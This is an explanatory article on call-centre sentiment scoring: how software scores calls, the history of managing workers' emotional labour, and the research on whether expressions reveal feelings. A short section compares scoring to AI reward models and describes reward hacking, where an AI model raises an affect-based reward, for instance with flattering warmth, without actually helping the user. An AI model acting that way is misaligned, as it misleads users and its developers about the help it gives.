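# Call-centre sentiment scoring and what it teaches about optimizing people and AI models against learned measures of feeling

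## What is call-centre sentiment scoring?

Call-centre sentiment scoring is the use of software to rate how positive the caller, the worker or the whole conversation sounded in a customer-service call. The software transcribes the recording, works out who said what, and analyses the words, the voices or both to produce a number called a sentiment score. Employers use these scores to choose calls for review and to coach workers, and some let them affect pay.

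A call centre is a workplace where staff handle large numbers of telephone calls for an organisation, including questions, orders, complaints, insurance claims and debt collection. Many also answer emails and online chats, so the industry now prefers the name "contact centre", and it calls the workers "agents". Software queues the calls and hands each one to a free worker, an arrangement that Christl (2023), in *Surveillance and Algorithmic Control in the Call Center*, likens to an assembly line. Christl's study rests mainly on vendors' manuals and marketing, so it is a better guide to what employers can buy than to which features they use. Genesys, the vendor Christl examined most closely, says its customers manage 720,000 workers through its cloud system.

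Before software scored calls, a supervisor or trained evaluator picked a few of each worker's calls, listened, and filled in a form with questions such as whether the worker had greeted the caller. Manual reviews like these usually cover less than 5% of calls, according to Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*. The reviews were slow, and evaluators were inconsistent. The reviews also dealt with feeling, since supervisors oversaw emotional labour (the management of one's feelings as part of a paid job) long before software measured voices.

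Calls differ so much that a worker's average score over a small sample depends heavily on luck. If the scores of one worker's calls have a standard deviation of 15 points on a hundred-point scale, an average over five calls will typically miss the worker's true average by about 7 points, and an average over 500 calls by less than 1. Scoring every call removes most of this random error, but it doesn't reduce errors that go in the same direction each time, such as those from a transcription system that mishears one accent.

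Call-centre sentiment scoring dates back to at least 2007, when Route Fifty's *Your call may be monitored* described a product that transcribed calls and searched the text for keywords. The product also took a baseline reading of a speaker's emotional state at the start of the call, then looked for departures from it in 20 voice variables, including tone, cadence and pace. The main changes since then have been in coverage and the arrival of language models that can answer questions about a whole conversation.

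### From a recording to a score

Jia and SungChu (2020), in *A Deep Learning System for Sentiment Analysis of Service Calls*, describe the older kind of pipeline. They started with 500 recorded calls to a health-benefits call centre, each between 4 and 26 minutes long. Software removed noise and long silences, transcribed the speech, and separated the speakers, a step known as diarization. Diarization doesn't identify which speaker is the worker, so the system searched for phrases like "How can I help" to decide. The average call contained 69 utterances, half of them shorter than three seconds. A word misheard at this stage changes the text that the model later scores, and a swapped speaker label, which Jia and SungChu found to be rare, attributes the caller's anger to the worker.

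The next step is to extract the features, the measurable properties a model uses to make its guess. Some features are the words spoken, and others describe the voice, such as its pitch and volume. The system computed the voice features over very short windows and summarised them with statistics such as the mean and standard deviation.

A classifier also needs examples that people have labelled. Three annotators marked each of the 1,410 segments in the first 20 calls as negative or non-negative under written rules. A caller who had never received a benefits card counted as negative because somebody else had caused the problem, but a caller who reported a wife's death to take her off the plan did not. The rule for workers was different. A segment in which the worker could not help counted as negative, even though the cause usually lay in the company's own processes or systems. Further rounds,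 in which classifiers labelled clips and people corrected some of the labels, brought the training set to 6,565 negative and 10,322 non-negative clips. The finished classifier therefore reproduces a particular set of rules that people chose.

Simpler products involve no training. The Genesys keyword system that Christl describes assigns points to phrases. "Great" and "thank you" can add to the score, while "unacceptable" and "ridiculous" can subtract from it. In one sample report, on a call of 3 minutes and 24 seconds, the caller's words scored −30 and the worker's scored +27, so the system gave the call −3. A few more pleasantries from the worker would have raised the score above zero, even if nothing had changed for the caller.

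Language models have replaced the middle of this pipeline. The employer writes a checklist, and a general-purpose model answers it from the transcript without labelled calls to learn from. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues, who work for the vendor Observe.AI, describe systems that answer questions such as whether the worker acknowledged the customer's concern. The model gives each yes or no a confidence score from 0 to 100 and writes a coaching note on the worker's strengths and weaknesses. At Dialpad, another vendor, Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) tested 22 models on such checklists in *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification*. One set had up to ten questions per call about service quality, and another had up to twenty about procedure, such as whether the worker had verified the caller's identity. The strongest models gave the reference answer about 86 to 88% of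 the time. Some cheaper models, which return only a permitted answer and its probability, did about as well, which matters to an employer who wants to score every call.

The points or answers then become one figure per call, and these are averaged into a figure per worker. Managers see the figures on a dashboard that can rank workers and flag outliers for coaching. CallMiner, another vendor in Christl's study, reduces a worker's "agent quality" to a single number. Its sample screen shows 87.5, with a remark that politeness and compliments were lacking. NICE sells a module that connects results to pay. In its demonstration, a worker's $1,000 payment depends on average call length, punctuality against the schedule, customer satisfaction and a quality score. It is unclear from the screens whether the $1,000 is a bonus or the whole wage. Christl writes that employers also use the data they record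 to discipline workers, and Mayilvaghanan and colleagues note that evaluation scores influence promotion.

### Live prompts, after-call scores and predicted satisfaction

Vendors often sell several functions in one package. *Avaya Conversational Intelligence* (2019), for instance, describes a product with live functions, post-call analysis, and dashboards that cover many calls. These functions affect workers differently, so we can't conclude much about one from evidence about another.

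Live prompts appear on the worker's screen while the caller is still talking. Cogito, a company that grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sells a well-known version. Its software measures features of speech including speed, interruptions and pauses. According to MIT News, fast speech may indicate annoyance, and a run of odd pauses may indicate disapproval or confusion. The software then prompts the worker to, for example, slow down or show more empathy. A manager at a call centre that used CallMiner's live product in 2018 estimated three to five notifications a minute, according to Christl.

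The American insurer MetLife has used voice prompts for years. Tech Brew's *Workplace surveillance gets an emotional upgrade* reports that its software measures the energy, pace and tone of workers' voices and shows a picture of a coffee cup on the screen if a worker sounds tired. According to a TIME account that Best Practice AI reproduces, Cogito reached ten of MetLife's US call centres within about a year. Managers there credited it with a 3.5% improvement in first-call resolution, meaning problems solved without a second call, and a 13% improvement in customer satisfaction. One worker said it had cut her average call time nearly in half, and another said it had helped her to slow down. These are testimonials from inside the company, and other changes in the call centres during that year may have contributed to the results.

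The pipeline described above produces after-call scores, which affect the worker later, through the manager. A recent case is Co-op Legal Services, part of the British grocery and funerals group, whose staff advise callers on wills, probate and estates. On 8 October 2026 the Guardian published a whistleblower's account of a new system there, built on technology from OpenAI. According to the summary in *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls* (Rose, 2026), the system assesses more than 50 aspects of each call, awards a percentage, and gives managers pass and fail scores, which they use to analyse performance. A news summary, *Co-op Legal Services uses AI to score every customer call* (2026), adds that the company had introduced the system within the previous two months, for dozens of staff, and partly to boost sales.

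The whistleblower called the system "oppressive and dystopian". The company rejected that, telling Rose that reviewing all conversations keeps standards consistent and allows better coaching, that empathy remains at the heart of the service, and that it had received no formal complaints. It also described the tool as support for staff and "not a decision-maker", though a manager could still use its scores to make decisions. The detail about sales deserves more attention than it got, because many of these callers are recently bereaved, and a score that partly rewards selling to them doesn't only measure how well the company looked after them.

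Predicted satisfaction, by contrast, is a model's estimate of the survey rating that a customer would have given. Companies want it because few customers answer surveys. In *What sentiment analysis can't see*, Potteiger (2026) worked with 70,450 written support conversations from an online fundraising platform, of which only 5.55% had a rating. The customers who do answer may also be happier. In *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026), those who answered averaged 3.62 out of 5, while the majority who did not averaged 2.91, though one model estimated the lower figure from the transcripts in a single run. *Graph Neural Networks to Predict Customer Satisfaction Following Interactions* (2021) describes one practical use of such estimates, in a corporate call centre that records and transcribes its calls, predicts satisfaction from the text, and uses the predictions to give workers feedback.

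A sentiment score and a satisfaction estimate can conflict for the same conversation. Potteiger gives the example of a customer with a stuck refund who keeps a polite tone throughout, ends with a thank-you, and then rates the service 1 out of 5.

### How common it is

*AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of more than 700 call-centre workers in Britain. Of those in telecoms and finance, 81.3% worked under constant voice recording. Pannini and Benassi write that this recording "typically includes" sentiment analysis, so the share of these workers whose calls get a sentiment score is probably high but somewhat below 81.3%. The figure covers only two sectors in one country, so it may not hold for the whole industry.

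Pannini and Benassi also interviewed union representatives from eight call centres, who said that sentiment-related measures can move the performance-related part of pay by up to 40%. For a worker with a bonus of £200 a month, that would be £80, which is enough to change how somebody talks on the phone but far less than 40% of the wage. The 40% is the representatives' figure for the maximum, not an average from payroll data.

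Managers and software suppliers typically tell workers that only the technical content of a conversation counts, but many representatives doubt it. Some workers saw their scores drop without explanation after the software was introduced, some could not easily get a manager to review a bad score, and many managers had only a limited grasp of how the software worked. The two accounts may differ less than they seem to, because a checklist question about whether the worker acknowledged the caller's concern is about content but is hard to answer without also judging manner.

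### Targets, proxies and reward models

A company that runs a call centre has, or should have, the target of solving callers' problems and treating them well. It can't measure this directly, so it uses a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the target, such as call length or a survey rating. Sentiment scores from a trained classifier and predictions of satisfaction are learned proxies, meaning that a model fitted to data computes them. A learned proxy picks up patterns in its data, including choices such as marking a worker's segment negative when the company's systems were at fault.

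How much harm a poor proxy does depends on optimization pressure, which is how strongly and thoroughly somebody selects or changes behaviour to raise the score. A dashboard that nobody opens creates almost no pressure, while a bonus tied to the score creates more. A worker under pressure can raise the score by learning to listen and fix problems, or by means that do not serve the target, such as adding warm phrases to a call that solves nothing. Raising the score by such means is called gaming, even when the worker does not intend to deceive anyone.

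According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it to control behaviour. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. "Target" here means the number people aim at, which is called a proxy above.

Developers of AI models face a similar scoring problem. A language model can produce endless answers to a request, and nobody can grade them all by hand. So developers show people pairs of answers, record which one they prefer, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. The reward model gives each answer a number, r. The predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is usually 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so equal numbers mean an even chance and a lead of one point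 means about 73%. A training algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher numbers. When the number comes from a user's real, predicted or simulated feelings, it is an affect reward, the nearest thing in AI training to a sentiment score. Gaming in this setting is called reward hacking, and it means that the reward rises without a rise in the target.

The two cases correspond part by part:

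| | Call centre | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Whose behaviour changes | The worker | The AI model |
| What produces the score | Scoring software | The reward model |
| What the score stands in for | The caller's interest | The developer's target, such as a user who gets real help |
| Where the pressure comes from | Coaching, pay, discipline | The training algorithm |

The two systems are more alike in their parts than in how they work. A worker can hear that a caller is confused, and may decide to tell the caller the truth even if it lowers the score. A training algorithm makes no such judgement. It pushes the AI model towards whatever the reward model scores highly, over far more conversations than one worker will ever have. A failure seen in call centres could therefore be worse in AI models. It could also be absent from them, if it came from something only the workers had, such as exhaustion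 after a day of forced cheer.

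## How did call centres manage workers' feelings before software scored them?

Employers trained, scripted and inspected workers' cheerfulness for decades before they could compute a score for it. Much of the vocabulary for describing this work comes from the American sociologist Arlie Hochschild, whose book *The Managed Heart* (1983) compared flight attendants with bill collectors. She introduced the term emotional labour, and stressed that it produces a facial expression and manner that other people can observe. Flight attendants had to make passengers feel welcome and safe, while collectors had to make debtors feel uneasy, so emotional labour doesn't always mean being nice.

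### Selling a feeling

In private life, people follow feeling rules, which are shared ideas about what one ought to feel. Someone bored at a friend's wedding may try to feel happier because a friend should. Employers add display rules about which emotions workers must show or hide. A worker can follow these by surface acting, which means putting on the required expression without trying to feel the emotion, or by deep acting, which means trying to feel the emotion so that the expression follows. Airline trainers encouraged deep acting, which leaves an attendant with less irritation to hide when it works. They suggested, for example, that attendants treat the cabin as their own living room and imagine a reason for a passenger's rudeness, such as fear of flying.

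Hochschild's central claim was that selling a feeling can estrange the worker from it. She compared this to Karl Marx's account of factory work. A factory worker who sells the use of his arm, at a pace somebody else sets, may stop regarding its movement as his own. A service worker similarly sells a smile, and sometimes the feeling behind it, to a company that decides when they are required. Feelings also carry information. Anger can alert a person to an insult, for example, so somebody who talks herself out of anger all day on instruction may become less sure what her own reactions mean. The claim concerns who controls a feeling, so it doesn't depend on the later research on acting and burnout.

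The best-known reply is that workers have more control than this account suggests. The sociologist Sharon Bolton, as summarised in Lloyd and Payne's *What is a skilled job?* (2008), argues that workers decide for themselves how much effort and sincerity to put into a display of feeling. They can give a rude caller an empty performance and a lonely one ten minutes of real company. Bolton concludes that handling people in this way is skilled work, whereas Hochschild had called it hard and demanding without explicitly claiming that it was a skill.

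Marek Korczynski, another sociologist, described call centres as "customer-oriented bureaucracies". Managers want calls to be quick and uniform, which is the bureaucratic part, but they also want each caller to feel individually looked after. The worker has to do both in the same few minutes. The workers Korczynski studied often enjoyed helping particular callers, and resented the targets partly for getting in the way. *Linguistic Regulation and Interactional Reality* (Hultgren, 2008) describes an agent whose greatest pleasure at work was chatting to customers and making them feel good. His supervisor often reprimanded him for long calls. One month he deliberately cut them short, and his statistics report came back with a handwritten note praising the "massive reduction in handle time".

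Lloyd and Payne argue that Bolton and others overstate how much discretion workers in routine call-centre jobs have, and that it is a mistake to count coping with a badly designed job as a skill. They interviewed managers, team leaders and agents at two British call centres, which they chose because the jobs there were among the simplest and most routine. In one section, about 100 agents followed a standard script to book heating appointments, in calls that mostly took three or four minutes. Lloyd and Payne's argument seems right about the most routine work, but it doesn't refute Bolton's narrower point, because even an agent with a full script decides how to say it.

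The same person can also feel both enjoyment and estrangement. Another agent told Hultgren that he always made sure a caller had no further problems, but wouldn't ask the company's set question, "is there anything else I can help you with?", because it struck him as insincere.

### How complete was the monitoring?

In 1998 Sue Fernie and David Metcalf, of the London School of Economics, described call centres as "the new sweatshops". They compared the monitoring to the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where inmates can never tell whether a guard is watching, so they behave as if one always is. On this view, call-centre workers police themselves, and the supervisor's power is close to perfect.

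Phil Taylor and Peter Bain, who studied Scottish call centres, agreed that the work was intense. They wrote in 1999 that the agent has "an assembly line in the head", meaning a constant awareness that another call will follow this one. But they rejected the idea that supervisors controlled everything and that workers policed themselves like prisoners. Listening to calls takes supervisors' time, workers find ways round the rules, and some join unions.

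Fernie and Metcalf's picture fits how call centres monitored workers' time better than how they monitored what workers said. *Styling the worker* (Cameron, 2000) describes supervisors who could see at the click of a mouse what everyone in the team was doing, and centres where operators had to key in a special code before going to the toilet. Managers checked what workers said much less often. *The Ups & Downs of Working in Telesales* (Orr, 2007) reports that managers at a British Gas sales centre near Glasgow listened to three calls per worker per month. That would be 0.3% of the calls for somebody who takes 50 a day, 20 days a month.

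Monitoring a small sample of calls can still have a large effect if agents don't know which calls are in it. At a Scottish financial company, assessors picked five or ten of each agent's calls at random every month, and coaches and managers also listened in unannounced. One agent there told Hultgren (2017, *New perspectives on language and gender*), "You cannot have an off day here." But agents could sometimes tell when nobody was listening. An agent in another study, whom Hultgren quotes, changed her accent and wording whenever she was sure that the supervisor wasn't listening, and was then curt with bad customers. So Taylor and Bain were closer to right about talk, at least while a person had to do the listening.

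### How friendliness became a checklist

Companies wrote down what friendliness should sound like, which gave supervisors a standard for judging agents. Cameron, a linguist, gathered material on seven British call centres that handled jobs such as directory enquiries, car-insurance claims and rail bookings, but based most of the analysis on manuals and assessment forms from four of them. Cameron distinguishes scripting, which fixes what workers say, from styling, which fixes how they say it. A script that requires "thank you" doesn't ensure that the worker sounds grateful.

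One company that authorised credit both scripted its calls exhaustively and assessed operators on a 12-point checklist, which included the question "Does the member of staff answer the phone with a smile?" Callers can't see a smile, so in practice this meant speaking with the lips in a smiling position. Other items covered volume, pace, and the small sounds that show a caller somebody is listening. According to the item on pitch, the "depth" of a worker's pitch would determine how sincere they seemed. Cameron points out that it is unclear what an assessor should listen for here, so each assessor presumably decided for themselves.

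The directory-enquiries company told its operators to sound as if they had "been waiting for that particular call all day" and expected them to finish a standard enquiry within 32 seconds. The car insurer wanted its workers to show empathy, and suggested asking questions such as "was anyone hurt?" and saying that an accident must have been very distressing. A utility company's checklist, which Cameron collected and Orr reproduces, included "Treat the customer as an individual" among the things every worker had to do on every call.

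Cameron's main argument is that this style closely resembles what is popularly thought of as women's language. The idea comes partly from the linguist Robin Lakoff, who proposed in 1975 that women had a characteristic way of speaking. Later research found that many women don't talk like that and some men do, but the idea survived in self-help books and folk belief. The speech it attributes to women includes much of what the call centres wanted, such as frequent smiling, expressive intonation, supportive listening noises, and questions that draw the other person out. The companies called this style good service, never feminine, and required it of men too. Cameron attributes the resemblance to employers having come to define good service as caring for customers and deferring to them, when the wider culture already associated care and deference with women.

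Some managers made the connection themselves. One, at an airline's reservation centre, told two other researchers that women were "naturally good at that sort of thing" and that the centre sometimes selected them because they were women. The men Cameron interviewed didn't think their gender was an issue. Like the women, they complained that the persona was artificial and sometimes extremely subservient. Cameron interviewed only six operators in all, so we can't conclude much from this about men in the industry generally. The documents are better evidence, and they show that companies took one style of friendliness and assessed everybody against it.

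The assessments also meant that workers had to satisfy their supervisors as well as customers. Some told Cameron that their job was in theory to serve the customer, but in practice they put the supervisor's requirements first because the supervisor's judgement affected them more directly.

### What agents said on recorded calls

Cameron could not record calls, so the study shows what companies asked of workers but not how far workers complied. Hultgren obtained 187 real calls, 79 from the Scottish financial company (pseudonym Thistle) and 108 from a Danish mobile-phone company (pseudonym Mermaid). The companies' documents contained 30 rules about how to talk. Hultgren watched assessments, saw that assessors never enforced some of the rules, and compared men and women on only the 17 that mattered in practice. A call counted as obeying or breaking a rule only if the rule could have applied,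 so a call in which nobody went on hold didn't count for or against the rule about putting callers on hold. Agents could obey a rule in different words with the same function, except for Thistle's greeting, which they had to say exactly.

Women followed nine of the 17 rules more often than men did. The difference was statistically significant for five of those rules and close to significant for the other four. There was no clear difference on the remaining eight. The widest gap was in Thistle's greeting, which women gave correctly in 31 of 42 calls (74%) and men in 6 of 29 (21%; the published figure of 29.7% is wrong). At Mermaid, women acknowledged the caller's problem as required in 18 of 50 calls (36%) and men in 5 of 33 (15%).

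If there were no real differences, 17 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about one false alarm on average, so five significant results are unlikely to be luck. But the tests treat every call as independent. If a few men supplied many of the calls, one man's habitual greeting could count several times. Some of the failures were also tiny. One man failed the greeting for adding "Group" to the company's name, a leftover from an old business arrangement. Another failed for also giving his first name, which most callers would surely find friendlier.

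Hultgren suggests that the women complied more because they were more attentive to rules in general. She doubts that they found a feminine style easier, because they also complied more with rules that had nothing feminine about them. For example, Mermaid required agents to ask a "transitional question", in which they asked callers to agree to future sales contacts. Agents of both sexes disliked it, but the men in the sample never asked it. Hultgren cites research on child development and schooling which found that adults reward girls for compliance and punish them more severely than boys for the same lapses, and she thinks the habit of complying may carry over into work. She also mentions that the longest-serving staff tended to be women and may have known better what assessors wanted. When she asked agents and managers whether an agent's gender made a difference, 34 of 41 said no.

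The gap between the two companies was wider still. These are the shares of eligible calls in which agents followed each rule, for the five rules where Hultgren found a significant difference:

| Rule | Thistle (Scotland) | Mermaid (Denmark) |
|---|---|---|
| Give the exact greeting | 52.1% | 0% |
| Acknowledge the caller's problem | 54.5% | 27.7% |
| Announce a hold in the required way | 78.6% | 12.0% |
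| Check that the caller has understood | 32.8% | 17.9% |
| Ask questions as prescribed | 4.8% | 44.7% |

The pattern is reversed in the last row because Thistle's rule was harder to follow. Its agents had to begin with open questions and finish with closed ones, while Mermaid's agents only had to ask two questions of any kind.

Hultgren attributes the rest to a Danish preference for getting to the point. When a Danish caller described a problem, the agent often replied by asking for an account number, while a Scottish agent was more likely to promise to find out what was happening first. Earlier research in tourist offices had found that Danes got to business faster than Germans and saw not wasting someone's time as considerate. The prescribed style came largely from North America. An American consultant had urged Mermaid's agents to thank customers for calling, and the agents resisted because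 it did not come naturally to them. The company's written standards included the phrase, but it does not appear in any of the recorded calls.

This explanation is plausible, but the study's design can't confirm it. It compared only one company in each country, and the two were in different industries. Thistle also monitored its agents more closely. It recorded every call and assessed each agent monthly, whereas Mermaid relied on outside consultants who phoned in posing as customers. Danish agents may have skipped the pleasantries partly because they were less likely to lose marks for it. Even so, a Danish agent who asks for the account number straight away may be treating the caller well by local standards, but would still lose the mark for acknowledging the problem.

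### What scripts are for

Scripts have practical uses, though critics often treat them as the worst part of the job because they seem to turn a person into a mouthpiece. In directory enquiries, operators followed a script to get the name, town and address that the search software needed, preferably in that order. At British Gas, some of the wording reflected legal duties, such as making sure that the right customer was on the line before discussing an account. Scripts also save employers money. One company in Cameron's study told its operators that a new standard speech would improve the service, but told supervisors in a memo that it hoped the speech would shorten calls.

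Scripts can also protect workers. For *Fast Food, Fast Talk* (1993), the American sociologist Robin Leidner studied McDonald's and a company that sold insurance door to door. Many of the insurance agents valued their script because it gave them confidence and a practised way to keep a customer from ending the conversation. A routine can also make an insult feel less personal, because the customer is rejecting the company's words. Deep acting asks workers to put their own feelings into the job, but someone who is plainly reciting can keep them out, which partly answers Hochschild. The protection weakens when the employer also insists that the script sound natural, as call centres usually did.

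Johanna Woydack worked for four years at a London call centre that rang businesses in about 20 languages. She interviewed more than 70 current and former staff and found that they learned from the scripts. The centre told clients that it used only native speakers, but it often put people with a weaker grasp of a language on its simplest campaigns, with a translated script. One agent compared the job to a language course "in which you are being paid instead of paying". Others said that the script had improved their grammar. Team leaders taught new staff to keep the script's main points and rewrite the rest until it sounded like them. An agent called the script "the tiny wheels on a bicycle", useful until you know when to let go. The better agents moved on to longer conversations in which they mostly listened and improvised.

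*Language management and language work in a multilingual call center* (Woydack, 2019) relies mostly on what agents said about themselves, without language tests before and after. Many of the agents were also underemployed graduates, who might have learned quickly in any job. But other fieldwork supports the finding that workers rewrite scripts. *Text trajectories in a multilingual call centre* (Woydack and Rampton, 2016) followed calling scripts from production to use and found that workers adapted them both individually and together. At British Gas, Orr found that managers sometimes asked successful agents to write down their own sales talk as a new script for the others. One agent said people who were selling nothing would listen to a neighbour who was selling well and try to steal the wording.

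Some of this freedom depended on nobody writing it down. In Woydack's call centre, the senior managers, who saw only the statistics and never listened to calls, wanted agents to follow the script word for word. The floor managers encouraged improvisation because they thought it brought better results, and they didn't want the software to record it. This protected good judgement, but it also meant that agents earned nothing extra for the skill.

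### The caller's name

Thistle scored its agents on building rapport with callers, which they could show by making small talk, ending with a personal remark such as a wish for a good holiday, or using the caller's name at least twice. Agents made small talk in 6.3% of calls and added a personal remark in 3.8%, but used the caller's name at least twice in 57%. A name takes under a second to say, whereas a question about the weather may get a long answer, and these agents also had targets for call length. They used the name three times or more in 27 of the 79 calls, and seven times in one. Hultgren calls this a by-product of the regulation and doubts that it created any rapport.

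The name count was therefore already a proxy for rapport before any model learned to score calls. Someone had written it by hand, and agents under pressure had found it the easiest item on the form to satisfy. The main difference from later systems is that a person checked it and could make exceptions. A coach can hear that an agent who never used the caller's name was kind and patient throughout, or that a quick "OK?" served the same purpose as the recommended "How do you feel about that now?"

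Coaches made such exceptions unevenly. The coaches Hultgren watched didn't analyse calls closely enough to notice when one sentence satisfied three rules. One marked an agent down for saying "in Estate" instead of "in your Estate". The agent appealed, several other coaches reassessed the call and consulted dictionaries, and the agent won. Thistle received about one appeal a month, and the original mark stood in 80 to 90% of cases. Orr found that British Gas managers had room to interpret their guidelines, and one knew them so well that she no longer looked at them. At Thistle, some managers went by their general impression of a call because they thought the scorecard divided conversations too finely. When senior management found out, it standardised the criteria further.

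## What does a sentiment score measure?

Suppose software gives a call a sentiment score of −5. A manager could take the number as a description of the words in the transcript, the sound of the voices, the feeling the caller expressed, the feeling the caller actually had, or the quality of the service. These readings need different evidence:

| Reading of the score | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
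| The words people used | The transcript matches the recording, whoever is speaking |
| The sound of the voices | Repeated measurements of the same speech give the same result |
| The feeling the caller expressed | People who hear the call agree with one another and with the software |
| The feeling the caller had | The caller's own report agrees with the score |
| The quality of the service | Better service leads to higher scores among callers with similar problems and starting moods |

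Evidence that a sentiment score captures what callers say doesn't establish that it captures how they feel, or how well they were helped. A perfect transcript can contain a sarcastic "thank you", and a caller can be delighted with advice about a will before the advice turns out to be wrong.

### Where the labels come from

A model learns to reproduce its labels, so what it measures depends largely on who supplied them. In speech research, the labels often start with instructions to actors. *Unrequited Emotions* (Wong, Talat and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 88 papers on speech emotion recognition and found that four of the six most popular datasets consist of acted speech. The most popular, IEMOCAP, in which actors perform scripted and improvised scenes, appeared in 41% of the papers, including work meant for screening emergency or customer-service calls. A customer who needs a refund has a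 reason to hide the anger that an actor would try to make obvious.

Outside annotators supply most of the other labels by listening to a clip or reading a message and marking the emotion they perceive. A model trained on these labels learns the annotators' perceptions, including any prejudices they share. Wong and colleagues point out that researchers often describe such models as identifying a speaker's true emotion, when they predict what a third party would think the speaker feels.

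Annotators also disagree, and the usual way of handling this can make a model look better than it is. For MSP-Podcast, a large collection of spontaneous speech, at least five people label each clip. According to *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (2025), clips on which they can't agree on one emotion are left out of the test set. This is reasonable because those clips have no agreed label to compare a prediction with, but the resulting accuracy applies only to the clearer clips, and an employer's software has to score the ambiguous calls too.

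Self-reports are the most direct evidence of what someone felt, but they are scarce. People may also misremember a feeling or not want to admit it.

Survey ratings reflect the customer's view of everything, including the product, the price, the wait and the worker. They also come only from the few customers who answer. A model trained on them could correctly learn that customers give low marks when the company refuses a refund. That would help predict satisfaction, but it would be unfair to use it to judge the worker who had to explain the refund policy.

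### What customers reported and what annotators saw

In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025) collected labels from both customers and outside annotators for the same conversations. Each of their 179 participants played a customer in 12 written chats, for a total of 2,148 conversations. Participants were told they were chatting with an automated agent, but a student was typing the replies, with instructions to steer the customer towards a positive, neutral or negative mood. The dataset, EmoWOZ-CS, is in Dutch with an English translation.

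Participants labelled the emotions in their own messages from their first conversation, and three outside annotators labelled one conversation per participant, 838 messages in total. Labat and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The annotators agreed with one another at 0.61 but with the customers at only 0.21, which means that annotators and customers disagreed 79% as much as they would have by chance.

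The annotators agreed almost perfectly about gratitude (0.96), presumably because customers write "thanks". But in 56% of the cases where either the customer or the annotator marked gratitude, only the annotator did. Customers sometimes reported relief where annotators saw gratitude. Software that adds points for "thank you", as the Genesys keyword system can, may therefore measure callers' manners more than their feelings.

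Part of the gap comes from definitions. Annotators marked "desire" when customers asked for something, while the customers, who had no training in the labels, rarely thought of a request as an emotion. The participants were mostly in their early twenties, came from the students' social circles, and were acting out invented problems. Real customers with money at stake might show their feelings more or hide them more, so 0.21 is not an estimate for real calls.

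Labat and colleagues also trained models to predict the annotators' labels. The models got about 74% of customer turns right in both languages, but half the turns were neutral, so a model that always answered "neutral" would score 50%. A stricter measure, macro-F1, combines missed cases and false alarms for each emotion and gives every emotion equal weight. The models scored about 0.43 on this measure, where 1 is the maximum. They did well on gratitude (about 0.9) but poorly on anger (about 0.4) and annoyance (0.11 in Dutch and 0.15 in English), which are the emotions a manager would probably most want to catch.

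Predicting the customer's next emotion before they wrote their next message was much harder. The best trained models reached 55%, only slightly better than always answering "neutral". GPT-5 nano, a small general-purpose model given instructions but no training examples, got 16% in Dutch and 21% in English, partly because it predicted "neutral" much less often. These results don't support the idea that software can use the last two turns of a written chat to warn a worker of anger before it appears.

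### Is expression good evidence of feeling?

The best-known case against inferring feelings from expressions is *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues. They examined research on faces to see, among other things, whether people who feel an emotion usually make the expected expression (reliability), whether people who make the expression usually feel that emotion (specificity), and whether these links hold across cultures and situations. They concluded that people scowl in anger more often than chance would predict, but on average less than about 30% of the time, and also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration.

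Suppose 10% of callers are angry, 30% of the angry callers show a certain sign of anger, and 5% of the others show it too. Out of 1,000 callers, 30 angry ones and 45 others show the sign. Software that flags it would miss 70 of the 100 angry callers, and 60% of its flags would be wrong. The 10% and the 5% are invented, but weak signals of uncommon states typically produce results like this.

In a reply, *Mapping the Passions* (2019), Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Dacher Keltner agreed that a theory of six emotions with one facial expression each is too simple. But they argued that its failure doesn't show that expressions carry little information. They said people express many more than six emotions, often in blends, and use the voice and posture as well as the face. Cowen later founded Hume AI, a company that sells software for measuring expression. In 2023 Zachary Witkower,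 Nicholas Rule and Tracy disputed a meta-analysis that found only weak links between emotions and facial expressions, arguing that the two reliably occur together.

Both sides accept that expressions carry some information but disagree about how much. Even a weak signal can be useful across many calls. If scores fall across 10,000 calls on the day a company changes its billing system, callers are probably less happy. But the same signal is poor evidence about one caller, and worse evidence about a worker's feelings, because workers are paid to sound cheerful whether or not they are. Barrett's review is about faces, so it applies to voices only by analogy.

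### How accurate is the software on real calls?

Companies rarely release recordings of their calls, so most published accuracy figures come from other kinds of speech. An exception is *Does the Voice Matter?* (Michael, Ellis and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by employees of Ufonia, a British company whose automated voice agent makes follow-up calls to eye patients. It tested how well AI models could detect frustration in 150 patient turns from six calls. Annotators had marked half of the turns as frustrated, so guessing would score 50%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 71% from the audio and 67% from the transcript. On acted speech with a similar mix of lengths, it scored 79% and 75%.

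Across more than 2,000 calls, about 59% of the patients' turns had only one or two words, compared with 13% in the full acted dataset. In one call a patient said "Some of the time" in a way that annotators heard as frustrated, and in another a patient used the same words without frustration, so a model given only the words can't get both right. When Michael and colleagues extended the test to 30 calls and five models, each model working from the transcript flagged only three or four of the 39 frustrated one-word turns.

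Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 23 of the 39 frustrated one-word replies from the audio, but only when the prompt told it to attend to how the patient spoke. It also flagged 77 one-word replies in which the patient was not frustrated, so about three quarters of its flags on such replies were wrong. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a newer model, caught only four of the 39. An employer therefore can't assume that scores will stay as accurate when its vendor switches to a newer model.

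These patients were talking to a machine, and the researchers had screened the pool of calls for signs of dissatisfaction, so the figures may not match those from an ordinary call centre. Averaging over a whole call wouldn't remove the transcript errors on short turns, because they mostly went in one direction, with terse frustration counted as calm.

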